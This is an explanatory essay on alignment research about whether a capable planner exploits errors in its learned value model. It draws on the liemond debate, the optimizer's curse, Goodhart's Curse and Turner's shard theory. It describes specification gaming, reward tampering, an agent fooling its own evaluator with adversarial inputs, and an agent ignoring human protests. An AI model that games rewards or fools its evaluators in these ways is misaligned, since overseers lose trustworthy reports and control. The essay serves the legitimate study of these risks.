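# Planning against learned values: whether a capable agent's search exploits the errors in its own value model

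## Learned values, planners and the two ways they are said to fail

A planning agent is an AI system that generates candidate plans, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predicted results and carries out the plan with the best score. Chess programs have worked roughly this way for decades, with scoring rules that people wrote by hand. Newer systems learn the scoring rule from examples or from rewards, and a learned rule is almost never exactly right. A strong planner is good at finding plans with high scores. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have argued for years about whether such a planner will be just as good at finding plans that score high by mistake.

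### The parts of a planning agent

The world model is the learned part of the agent that predicts the outcome of a plan, given the present situation. The value model is the learned part that scores how good a state, an outcome or a plan is. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, it is usually called the value function and estimates how much reward the agent will collect from a given state onwards. The planner is the procedure that generates candidate plans, uses the world model to predict their outcomes and the value model to score them, and picks one.

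A little notation makes the problem easier to see. Write W(p) for the outcome that the world model predicts for a plan p, and V for the score that the value model gives to an outcome. An idealized planner picks the plan with the highest V(W(p)). The designers care about a different quantity, U(p), which is how good the real consequences of the plan would be by their standards. Call the gap between the two the error, e(p). Then

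V(W(p)) = U(p) + e(p)

and a planner that selects for the left-hand side selects for both terms on the right. A plan can win because it is good or because the agent overrates it. Statisticians know one consequence as the optimizer's curse: an option that wins on its estimated value has, on average, an estimate that is too high.

No real planner compares every plan. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps, so it has to choose which ones to evaluate. In one common design, Monte Carlo tree search, an action network proposes promising moves, the world model predicts where they lead, the value model rates the results, and the search explores the branches that have scored well so far more than the others. Search pressure is how strongly any such procedure selects for a high score, measured by the number of candidates it compares or the number of improvement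 steps it takes.

In some agents, a single network turns observations directly into actions, without a separate planner or value model, and any planning it does is spread through the whole network. The argument that search exploits errors in the value model applies most clearly to agents with an explicit planner, and people on different sides of the debate have often had different designs in mind.

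### Diamonds and liemonds

Suppose engineers train an agent to collect diamonds. The alignment researcher Alex Turner used this goal in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* because it avoids the complexity of human values and the question of what future people want, while still testing whether designers can direct an agent toward a chosen goal. His standard of success is deliberately narrow. The agent succeeds if it acquires and produces many diamonds and does not pursue some odd proxy, even if it could have made more diamonds and is a disaster in every other respect.

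During training, the agent comes across many diamonds, receives reward for them and forms a concept of "diamond", which it then uses to score outcomes. The concept correctly classifies everything in the training environment, but it also includes a lookalike that never appeared there. In a forum debate on these questions, one participant called the lookalike a "liemond" and stipulated that liemonds are much easier than diamonds to produce in bulk.

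Suppose the agent can make either 100 diamonds or 100,000 liemonds with its budget, and its value model gives one point for each stone it classifies as a diamond. The diamond plan scores 100 and the liemond plan scores 100,000, but liemonds are worth nothing to the designers, so the liemond plan's entire score is error.

The story doesn't specify how much the agent knows. In one version, the agent has information that separates the two stones, for instance that diamonds are carbon crystals and liemonds are not, but its value model doesn't use it. Choosing a liemond would then be a mistake by the agent's own standards, and the agent might catch it. In another version, nothing in the agent treats the stones differently. It values diamonds-or-liemonds, so choosing a liemond is a mistake only from the designers' point of view, and the agent has no reason to guard against it. Some of the dispute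 comes from people reasoning about different versions of the example.

### What a search for high scores can exploit

The error in the agent's score can come from the world model. If the diamond agent's world model wrongly predicts that an ordinary workshop vice will turn pencil lead into diamonds, the planner picks the vice because it looks like an easy way to make them, and the agent ends up with crushed graphite. The value model may still be flawless, since it correctly rates a heap of diamonds as good. Something similar happens when the designers' own model of the world is wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) includes the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. Krakovna and colleagues trace cases like this to a failure of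 abstraction, and expect real tasks to contain similar false assumptions that the designer was unaware of making.

The error can also lie in the value model, or in the learned concepts it relies on. In the liemond case proper, the world model correctly predicts 100,000 liemonds, but the value model scores them as diamonds.

Suppose engineers give up on instilling a concept of diamonds in an agent and instead build one that aims for a high grade from an inspector, who rates each plan by how many diamonds he expects it to produce. The agent now needs a model of the inspector, and the plan with the highest predicted grade may be one that confuses or manipulates him. In the discussion under Turner's 2022 essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a critic objected that the argument conflated an inspector in the world, whom the agent's actions can affect, with an evaluator that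 only scores plans inside the agent's head before it acts. Turner replied that he meant the scoring of plans, and that his argument did not depend on physical interference with the evaluator. The critic also saw no link between how open-ended the domain is and the danger of fooling an evaluator inside the agent's head. Turner thought there was one, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and because a real-world plan can exploit an evaluator's particular insecurities in ways that a position in a video game probably cannot.

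Finally, an agent can exploit the reward signal used to train it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to place a red block on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead. Rewards from human judges can be exploited too. In another of their examples, an agent meant to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. They also raise the possibility of reward tampering, in which an advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

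The argument concerns the agent's own value model and concepts. It also covers errors in the world model, because the planner uses the combined score V(W(p)) and will favour an overrated plan whichever part overrated it. People most often confuse this argument with the case of an outside evaluator. Turner's side of the debate holds that the argument succeeds against agents that aim at an evaluator's verdict and fails against agents that have values of their own. Flaws in the reward signal matter indirectly, because they are a source of flawed values and because researchers have found exploitation easiest to measure there.

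In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at FAR AI considered when a main system would exploit flaws in a helper model that trains or monitors it. They judged exploitation more likely when the helper directly supplies the signal that training optimizes the main system for, or when the main system is aware of its own situation. They judged it less likely when the optimization pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the main system's internals. The risk also depends on the main system's ability, including the computing power it can use to find an exploit. By these criteria a planner's value model seems vulnerable, since the planner chooses plans by the value model's output. Turner's reply is, in effect, that a sensible agent doesn't relate to its values in that way.

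### Optimization in training and optimization when deciding

A planning agent involves two kinds of optimization, training and planning, and arguments that switch between them without notice cause a good deal of confusion. Training changes the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how its networks respond to any input. After the agent acts and receives a reward, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. After many such steps the agent has different habits, and perhaps different values. When the agent decides what to do, its planner compares plans and picks one, and the weights stay fixed.

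The robot arm flipped the block because flipping had earned reward and training had made it a habit. This explanation doesn't require the arm to have compared flipping with stacking and preferred flipping. By contrast, the diamond agent that turns to liemonds never received any reward for a liemond. It compared plans and rated the liemond plan highest.

Training also repairs the errors that come up. If the agent makes a heap of liemonds during training and the engineers give it a low reward, the next updates will lower the value model's score for liemonds. Once the engineers stop giving feedback, nothing lowers that score. By then, the planner may be working in surroundings that allow new kinds of lookalike, and it may reach plans that no training episode reached.

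The line between the two is not always sharp. Some agents go on learning while in use. Others, called actor-critic agents, have one network (the actor) that chooses actions and another (the critic) that estimates their value. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, but the trained actor can choose an action without consulting the critic or comparing plans. The liemond debate stalled partly over whether such an actor inherits the critic's errors and would search for new ways to exploit them.

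### Adversarial inputs, extreme solutions and wrong goals

An image classifier, a network that assigns labels to pictures, may label nearly every ordinary photograph correctly and still fail on one that somebody has deliberately altered. The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the score for "ostrich", shifts every pixel a tiny amount in that direction, and repeats. A photograph of a school bus can then get the label "ostrich" with high confidence, though it looks unchanged to a human. An adversarial input is one on which a learned model gives a confidently wrong answer, found either by searching for such answers or as a side effect of some other search. For planners, the second route is the relevant one, because a planner that improves a plan step by step to raise its score treats the value model much as the attacker treats the classifier,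 though nobody intends an attack. The method of search makes a difference, however, since picking the photograph with the highest "ostrich" score from a hundred ordinary ones will most likely give a picture of an ostrich.

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be an extreme case that the designers did not have in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, described the idea in Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page he last edited in 2016. His main example is a response to Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful enough agent would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because more faces fit if each one is smaller. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained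 features to extreme values. The diamond agent would have this trouble even with a perfect concept of diamond. If its score counts stones, the highest-scoring plan is to make dust in which every grain is real diamond. A modest goal may not help either. Suppose an agent scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron. Yudkowsky offers all this as a hypothesis about advanced agents, and adds that a weaker agent may behave normally because the extreme options are still out of its reach.

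Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there, as when an agent trained on game levels with a coin always at the right-hand end learns to run right and ignore the coin. Their formal definition requires that the agent earn low reward in the new environment, and that its behaviour there be, on average, more probable if it is pursuing some objective than if it is running a fixed routine with no objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting; if it is not, they count the failure as one of ability. They do not require that the system represent a goal internally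 or desire to pursue it. They distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, the robot arm's failure, in which the designers specified the wrong thing, because a goal can misgeneralize even when all the feedback was correct. This could happen to the diamond agent. Every stone it met in training was a real diamond and every reward was deserved, but pursuing "clear, hard, glittering stone" would have earned exactly as much reward as pursuing "diamond". In a town full of liemonds, it would take the first one it found, with almost no search.

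Learned values are said to fail in two ways. In one, the planner goes to an extreme that the values permit. In the other, the values were wrong from the start and the agent competently serves them. The liemond has elements of both failures.

### Three views and what divides them

Some argue that a capable planner will find inputs that its value model overrates simply by searching for high scores, so learned values would have to withstand an adversarial search to be safe. Turner holds that an agent's values direct its search and are not a score it tries to raise, and that an agent able to think about its own planning would avoid plans that fool its own evaluations. Others reply that both kinds of agent can fail, because an agent that acts on its own values can still have different values from its designers, and will then pursue them as competently as an agent that seeks a high grade from an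 evaluator.

Experiments can settle part of this. Researchers can let existing planners that use learned models search longer and see whether their choices get worse. They can also measure how fast performance decays when a system optimizes hard against a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs, although applying such results to an agent's own values takes a further argument. Another part is the mathematical question of whether a small error in the values leads to a small loss under strong search or a nearly total one, and how far the answer depends on how common very large errors are.

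Turner's view makes its most distinctive prediction about what capable systems do when they could recognise an input that would fool their evaluator. It remains unclear whether a liemond failure should be attributed to the training that formed the concept or to the search that found its weak spot. The answer matters in practice because more varied training examples might fix a bad concept but would not help with diamond dust.

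## The case that planning seeks out the errors in learned values

Alignment researchers often want an AI system's values to hold up against an adversary. This makes sense for a public chatbot, because some of its users really are trying to break it. The debate that produced the liemond began when someone asked where an adversary would come from for an agent working alone on a task. The questioner suspected that a system trying to break its own safety properties must already have gone badly wrong somewhere else. Another participant replied that the adversary is the agent's own planner. Even without malice, the planner looks for plans with high scores, and because some of the highest scores are mistakes, it is in effect looking for mistakes.

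The argument behind that reply has five premises:

1. An agent learns its values from a finite amount of data, such as examples, rewards and human corrections.
2. The resulting value model is wrong about some plans, and nobody knows in advance which ones.
3. The planner ranks plans by the score that the value model gives them.
4. Ranking by score favours plans that the value model overrates.
5. A more capable agent compares more plans, and can carry out kinds of plan that never came up in training.

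People who make this argument conclude that a capable enough planner will settle on a plan that its value model rates highly but its designers would have rejected. They grant that the model may get all the ordinary cases right, but argue that if engineers can only make it reliable on those cases, it will still have many flaws that a search could find.

### The planner as the adversary

The reply's example was an agent built around Monte Carlo tree search. Suppose the diamond agent works this way and is in a town with a mine and a workshop. Its action network rates "go to the mine" as the most promising move and gives "try the workshop furnace" a probability of a few per cent. The search follows the mine branch first, where the world model predicts 100 diamonds and the value model scores them at 100. Eventually the search also samples the furnace. The world model correctly predicts a tray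 of glittering stones that are not diamonds, but the value model, which had no such stones in its training data, scores them at 400.

Tree search returns to branches that have scored well, so it now spends more of its time on the furnace. There it finds bigger furnaces and cheaper ingredients, and each improvement raises the score, which draws in more of the search. By the time the agent has to move, most of the simulated futures involve the furnace, so the agent walks to the workshop. The action network correctly gave the furnace a low probability, and the world model made no mistake. The value model overrated one outcome, and that was enough to draw the search towards others like it.

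The participant who gave this example did not think it applied to every AI system. He argued that language models, when ChatGPT was new, had no planning module and needed protection only from hostile users. He said much the same of Gato, a system trained to predict human actions. But he could not think of a reinforcement learning design that might scale to a very capable agent and would not search for inputs that fool its value function. The exemption gets weaker once developers also use rewards to train a language model to carry out long tasks.

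According to this argument, training can repair such errors as they come up and still leave the agent with a habit of looking for them. Suppose the agent stumbles on a flaw in its value network about once every 100 training steps. Exploiting the flaw gives it an abnormally high score, which strengthens whatever tendency in the action network led it to try something odd. The human judges mark the result as bad, and over the next 50 steps or so training corrects the value network. The tendency then stops being reinforced, but training never penalizes it directly, because the correction went to the value network. Another 50 steps later the agent finds a new flaw, and the tendency is strengthened again. This occasional strengthening might be enough to keep the tendency alive against weight decay, the routine shrinking of a network's weights during training. The agent would then leave training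 with a value network free of the flaws it had found but with its habit of looking for flaws intact, so it could exploit new ones it finds outside training.

The figures of 100 and 50 steps are made up, and nobody in the debate offered an experiment. A fair reply is that the tendency to try odd things gets no net reinforcement, while the tendencies that lead to real diamonds keep being reinforced, so the odd tendency should lose influence relative to the others. Much depends on the design. In the tree-search programs that play Go and chess, the action network learns to imitate the moves that the search preferred. Once the value network stops overrating an odd move, training makes that move less likely. It is less clear whether training also weakens a general tendency to try odd moves, which is what would matter in a new environment.

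Engineers could also send the penalty to the action network, so that the agent learns to avoid plans on which its value network is wrong. The participant who raised this idea expected it to discourage exploration during training. He also doubted that a learned rule against exploiting the value network's errors would carry over to new situations any better than the value network itself.

### The optimizer's curse in numbers

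The premise that ranking favours overrated plans comes from research outside AI. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always picks it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

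Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally valuable, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment drops to 0.54. The original paper reported a disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation, and the corrected disappointment shrinks much more slowly as the options' values move apart. Errors that the options share do less damage, since an agent that overrates every plan by the same amount will still choose correctly.

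*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the general result. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because each estimate is right on average, that difference averages zero for the best option, so it must average zero or more for the chosen option.

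The proof works for errors of any shape, but it assumes that the estimates are right on average whatever the true values are. A learned value model may not meet that condition. If it underrated everything unfamiliar, the chosen plan might turn out no worse than estimated. With liemonds, the model fails the condition in the other direction, because it overrates them every time.

The more useful case for a planner is one in which plans differ in true value. Suppose the plans' true values and the value model's errors are independent draws from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan's score is its true value plus its error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2. If κₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve, the highest score among n plans averages √2 × κₙ. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a plan with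 score s has an expected true value of s/2. The highest-scoring plan is therefore worth κₙ/√2 on average, a special case of a formula that Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, derived with job interviews in mind.

κₙ is 1.54 for ten plans. For 100 plans it is 2.51, which is half the expected sample range of 5.015 given in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). For a million plans it is 4.87, using the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

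| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | True value of the really best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.87 |

Half of the winning score is error, however many plans the planner compares. The error grows as the planner searches more, as the argument predicts, but the true value grows just as fast. A planner that compares a million plans instead of 100 gets nearly twice as much true value for its designers, and it always gets about 71% of what a planner with a perfect value model would get.

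This pattern holds even when the errors are much larger. If they are ten times as large as the real differences between plans, the highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 25 but is worth only 0.25. The highest-scoring of a million scores about 49 and is worth 0.48. The agent overestimates its chosen plan about a hundredfold and gets almost no guidance from its values, but searching harder still doesn't hurt its designers.

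The plan that a learned value model scores highest is rarely the best one available. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that when two normally distributed quantities are imperfectly correlated, the chance that the same item ranks first on both shrinks towards one in n as the sample size n grows. A planner comparing a million plans will therefore almost certainly miss the best one. But the plans its model ranks highest are still well above average in true value, which is good enough for most purposes.

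So the optimizer's curse does not by itself imply that planners pick plans their designers would reject. *The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first, that maximizing a proxy achieves less of the true goal than maximizing the goal directly, is true by definition. The second, that the true goal eventually declines as the proxy is maximized more strongly, is false for some proxies, including one described in the table above. Establishing the second claim requires a further premise about where the errors lie and how large they get.

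### Goodhart's Curse

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a company pays programmers for each line of code, it will get more lines, but the line count will be a worse measure of how much work they did. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines this law with the optimizer's curse. Suppose an AI learns a utility function U that is meant to match people's values V. If the AI strongly optimizes U, it will tend to end up where U is higher than V, even if U is right on average. Yudkowsky compares it to a genie that seems to hunt for loopholes in a wish, though it has no ill will and may not know what the person wanted. The AI looks for very high values of U, and those are unusually likely to be places where U is wrong. He adds that an agent that improves a single plan step by step, without listing its options, will also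 move toward plans that U overrates.

In one of his examples, which supplies the missing premise, an agent has ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and its estimates of those are off by about $100. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent will probably pick a bad option, because its estimate for at least one of them is likely to be far too high.

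If the agent chose at random, it would average −$5. If it compares one good option with one bad one, it picks the bad one about 38% of the time and averages about −$1.50, so a little search helps. If it compares all ten, it picks a bad option about 90% of the time and averages about −$17. With hundreds of options of each kind, it would almost always end up at −$20. Every error in this example follows a bell curve, as in the table, but here the errors are much larger on the worst options, which is enough to make a long search worse than none.

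The premise is that the value model's largest errors fall disproportionately on bad plans. There is reason to expect this in practice, because a value model is likely to be least accurate on the plans least like its training data, and a plan far outside anything the designers had in mind has no particular reason to be good by their standards. If extreme errors are common, they can also do the damage without any such link to bad plans. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for his curse, and he gives the bell-curve case as one where choosing the highest score will probably get a very good result.

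The example of an AI with the goal of making humans smile hints at when planning would exploit errors in learned values. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, and the AI might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness. The best outcome for happiness would contain more smiles than usual, but only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible number. That outcome scores well on the proxy, but the universe of smiley faces scores much higher. A weak search might find the happy outcome, while a strong search would move on to the smiley faces.

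An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable could discount them, as Smith and Winkler recommend. It would start from a prior, a view of what options of this kind are usually worth, and move each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. In the table above, this would halve every score. The agent would no longer be disappointed, but it would choose the same plan because the order of the scores would not change. In the ten-option example, discounting does change the choice. If the agent knew how noisy each estimate was, and that such options are usually worth about −$5, give or take $15, it would reduce a noisy estimate of $100 to about −$3. It would barely change a precise estimate of $12, and so would pick a good option.

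Yudkowsky objects that the prior and the noise estimates can be wrong too, and that a search over a very wide range of plans will tend to find the ones for which the agent underestimates its own uncertainty. He makes the same point about an agent that treats its values as a provisional estimate of a formally defined target, such as a particular specification of "whatever human brains value". While the agent knows little about brains, it is cautious and takes human protests as evidence about the target. Later it learns to scan a brain in detail and concludes that giving people heroin best satisfies the definition the engineers wrote. It is now certain, so protests no longer change its mind. Its estimate matches the formal target, which still differs from what people really wanted. Yudkowsky thinks it may help to build agents that optimize only mildly, or that stay close to plans people have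 already approved, but he expects strong search to find the flaws in imperfect versions of these as well.

### Soares's criticism of the diamond proposal

In October 2022, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Turner's proposal for training a diamond-seeking agent. He expected the training to produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. Making it intelligent would require environments where it needs to think, and the rewards there would also encourage goals related to understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even if something like a diamond goal formed, many others would form alongside it, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in certain styles, or for being near diamonds. The agent would later reflect on these values and settle the conflicts between them, and the result would be very sensitive to how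 it did so. Soares compared this to a person who loves to mock a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger than the unease, but it might not survive reflection. He expected that the best outcome according to the agent's eventual values would involve filling the universe with something other than diamond.

Turner answered each point. His proposed curriculum already included tasks that demand thought, such as chess and hard mazes, with a diamond at the end. He agreed that the agent might form the wrong goals and said this was one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training could prevent it. He also asked why the agent would care only about glitter, rather than about both glitter and diamonds. He argued that an agent reflecting on its values would reject any change that led to fewer diamonds if it mostly decided by how many diamonds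 would result, though he conceded that the question needed much more serious work. He had never claimed to be building a pure diamond maximizer. A note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* in December 2022 describes getting an agent to settle on optimizing a single quantity of that kind as extremely hard and unnatural.

Soares's case rests mostly on the claim that learned values go wrong. Search matters mainly in his prediction about the end state, where a powerful agent finds the outcome that best satisfies its muddled values. Turner's reply about reflection doesn't directly address this prediction, because an agent may guard its values carefully against change and still have a concept of diamond that a strange enough object would satisfy.

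Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker accept a version of this in their 2022 essay against designs that exploit adversarial inputs. They imagine an agent that has a human-like concept of diamonds and is more strongly motivated the more diamonds it expects to have. The agent scores every possible plan and picks the highest-scoring one. They conclude that it would choose a plan that produces whatever objects activate its diamond concept most strongly, rather than one that makes many diamonds. In that setting, being motivated by a real concept of diamonds rather than by an inspector's verdict does not protect the agent.

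They reject brute-force search as a model of how real agents plan. Turner gives the example of choosing between three research directions while in a bad mood. His mood may lead him to drop the best one, but he is comparing a few sensible ideas, and he doesn't expect such a mistake to kill him. An agent that considers every possible sequence of actions over a long period runs into trouble because some of those sequences would mislead almost any way of judging them.

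### What is proved, what is measurable and what is assumed

Agents learn their values from finite data. There is good evidence that the resulting value models contain errors, since researchers who search for inputs that fool a neural network usually find them. It is less certain that an agent could reach such inputs by acting in the world, because an attacker can set every pixel of a photograph, while a planner can only choose among outcomes it expects its actions to bring about.

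Ranking provably favours overrated plans if the estimates are right on average. A longer search also provably leaves the designers better off if the errors follow the same bell curve for every plan. The conclusion that a longer search eventually hurts them depends on the largest errors falling on bad plans, or on very large errors being common. Researchers can test whether real value models have such errors by running the same planner for longer and checking the real results.

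Comparing more plans raises the expected error in the value estimate of the plan an agent chooses. But an agent could also become more capable by proposing better plans to begin with, or by improving its value model, and either might reduce the number of bad plans it has to reject. The claim that more capable agents will exploit errors in their value models more therefore rests partly on a forecast, which no theorem supports, that the range of plans they can search will grow faster than the accuracy of their value models.

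The remaining premise is that the agent ranks plans by their learned score and picks the highest. This is close to true by construction for a tree-search program, although the program's action network determines which plans are considered. It looks doubtful for a person choosing what to do next month, because people discard most possible plans without scoring them and can become suspicious of a plan that looks too good. Turner's side of the debate holds that capable AI agents would plan more like people than like tree-search programs.

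## The reply that values direct the search and are not its target

Turner set out his case for agents that plan as people do in a series of posts from late 2022. If he is right, such an agent's values don't have to withstand a search for their weak spots. Turner had worked out the underlying account of values with Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University.

### Agents that aim at a grade

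Turner uses "grader-optimizer" for an agent whose main or only aim is to maximize an evaluator's output. If G(p) is the evaluator's grade for a plan p, an ideal grader-optimizer looks for the plan with the highest G(p), regardless of what its designers wanted the grade to measure. The evaluator can be a mathematical function or an imagined judgement, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while.

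An agent can receive grades, or use them, without being a grader-optimizer. Engineers might reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond. The rewards change its weights, but the resulting robot may want diamonds, or shiny things, and not care about rewards. A man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader-optimizer either. He would be one if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun.

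Turner and Baker explain the difference using the example of a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. They call the first version of the boy value-child and the second evaluation-child, and at first both act alike. Evaluation-child picks the plan that his mental model of his mother rates highest. As he gets cleverer, he notices her crush on the gym teacher. His model of her then rates plans slightly higher if they put him near the gym, so he spends a little less effort on schoolwork. Later he studies the model itself. It usually returns an 8 or a 9, but he finds that it returns ten million if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, so by his standards doing that is now an excellent plan.

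Value-child rejects any plan that he predicts will involve slacking. He may become just as clever and learn just as much about his mother, but the scribbles involve no schoolwork, so he has no use for them.

Some readers doubted that such a mind could work, so Turner described value-child's first morning in detail. The boy meets friends who are talking about a video game. His world model predicts that if he stays with them, he will daydream about the game in his maths class and learn less. Because he now values working hard, his planner looks for the cause of the problem and a way to remove it. He asks a friend about problem 3 of the homework and starts to walk away. He rates the resulting plan highly, but he found it by trying to learn maths, not by searching for a high rating.

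The parable assumes that the mother succeeds in giving her son the value she intended. Turner acknowledged that if one assumes good values, it trivially follows that the agent behaves well. He argued that an agent with its own values can at least behave well without a flawless evaluator, while a grader-optimizer can't.

Some alignment proposals divide the work into finding a good evaluator, called outer alignment, and making the agent want high scores from it, called inner alignment. Turner's follow-up essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls the search for a robust evaluator unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. An agent that really wants high scores will look for plans that fool the evaluator, so better inner alignment leaves less room for mistakes in the evaluator. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator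 that can withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the agent. These are personal estimates, and he allowed for easy cases, such as an evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance and 0 to everything else, which leaves the agent nothing to exploit. The problem arises when designers want a plan that they could not have specified themselves.

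### Values as influences on decisions

Turner uses "value" to mean something inside an agent that, in some range of situations, influences its decisions towards plans with certain results. He and Pope call these influences shards. The agent's policy is a function π from C, the set of mental contexts it can be in, to A, the set of its possible actions. Its shards are parts of the machinery that computes π.

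Turner imagines his own liking for candy as thousands of small rules that a lifetime of rewards has built up. One rule makes him reach for candy when he sees it. Another makes "get candy" a subgoal for his planner if he is hungry, his blood sugar is low and the plan he is considering could lead to candy. A third makes him salivate if he hears the word "candy" while hungry.

A value of this kind can be imperfect in many ways and still work. Turner would still like candy if he lost the salivation rule, or if it took effect at a lower level of hunger. The concept of candy matters more, because replacing it with "flower" throughout would leave him eating flowers when hungry. But two people can have slightly different concepts of candy and both like it. Two pupils can also care about school in different ways, one practising exam tricks and the other forgetting a quiz because she was reading about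 physics, and both will probably do well.

A bad influence may do little harm if the agent knows what triggers it. Turner's example is a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he and his wife stay at a particular holiday home. If he knows this and isn't there already, he will stay away and try to rid himself of the tendency. Charles Foster, who commented on drafts of the posts, pointed out that dependence on context also has a drawback, because an influence that engineers produce in one setting may not operate in a new one where they want it.

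Turner thinks that if values are influences, "maximize my liking for candy" is a type error, meaning that it applies an operation to the wrong kind of thing. Such an influence, called a shard, may not output a number, so there may be nothing to maximize. He grants that somebody could search for the input that makes the relevant neurons fire fastest, and that this input would probably have little to do with candy, even though he likes candy. So he agrees that a search could find weak spots in values, but he denies that an ordinary agent runs that search on itself.

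In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Pope said that people's values affect both which plans they think of and how they rank those plans. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think first of firefighters, not of an explosion that would also get her out by throwing her body clear. If few of the plans that come to mind are badly overrated, picking the best-looking one does little harm.

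Pope added that people can take a half-formed plan and keep adjusting it in the direction their preferences favour. This is uncomfortably close to how an attacker alters a photograph to fool a classifier. Whether it stays harmless depends on how many adjustments they make and how far those adjustments take them from familiar situations.

### Why the agent would think of liemonds

In the forum debate about liemonds, one participant defended a similar view. His opponent saw the planner as the part of the agent that tries to raise the value function's score. The participant saw it as a tool that needs a goal, such as finding a route to the bar or a strategy for getting promoted. The agent could give it the goal of maximizing the value function's output, but would usually have no reason to. The agent could also reject a plan that was too extreme or conflicted with another goal. The participant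 accepted that an agent that uses tree search to pick the action with the highest expected score optimizes for its value function, but he didn't think a capable agent had to work that way.

He then asked what would lead the agent to think of liemonds. Training rewarded it for getting diamonds, which strengthened the habits of thought that had led to them, such as studying how diamonds form. It was never rewarded for finding a loophole in its concept of a diamond, so it never learned to look for one. He agreed that the agent would accept a liemond if it came across one. But liemonds and diamonds come from different processes, so an agent that reads about diamonds and visits jewellers will mostly learn how to get diamonds, and success would reinforce the methods that find real ones.

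He also assumed that the agent would keep updating its value function after deployment. That would help only if some feedback distinguished the two stones. His opponent was thinking of an agent whose engineers had stopped correcting it.

The opponent's best counterexample was a person who cares about saving lives. All her experience of saving lives involves flesh-and-blood people. Yet she may decide that a person whose mind runs in a pleasant computer simulation is still alive, and start helping people freeze their heads to be uploaded later. Evolution works through genes, and uploaded people have none, so in evolutionary terms this is a bizarre loophole. She found it while looking for ways to save more lives, not for a flaw in her values, and her concept of a life included uploaded people.

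The defence therefore works best when lookalikes come from a process unrelated to the real thing. An agent that studies geology is unlikely to invent a liemond by accident, but one looking for cheaper ways to manufacture diamonds could easily come across a process whose product it can't tell from a diamond, without wanting to exploit its own concept.

### Thinking about what to think about

Turner's case is strongest for agents that can think about their own thinking, which he calls reflective. For example, a writer may ask whether another five minutes on a paragraph will improve it. Turner supposes that a reflective agent answers such questions by using its world model to predict its future thoughts. The agent's values then influence what it chooses to think about next, as they influence its other decisions.

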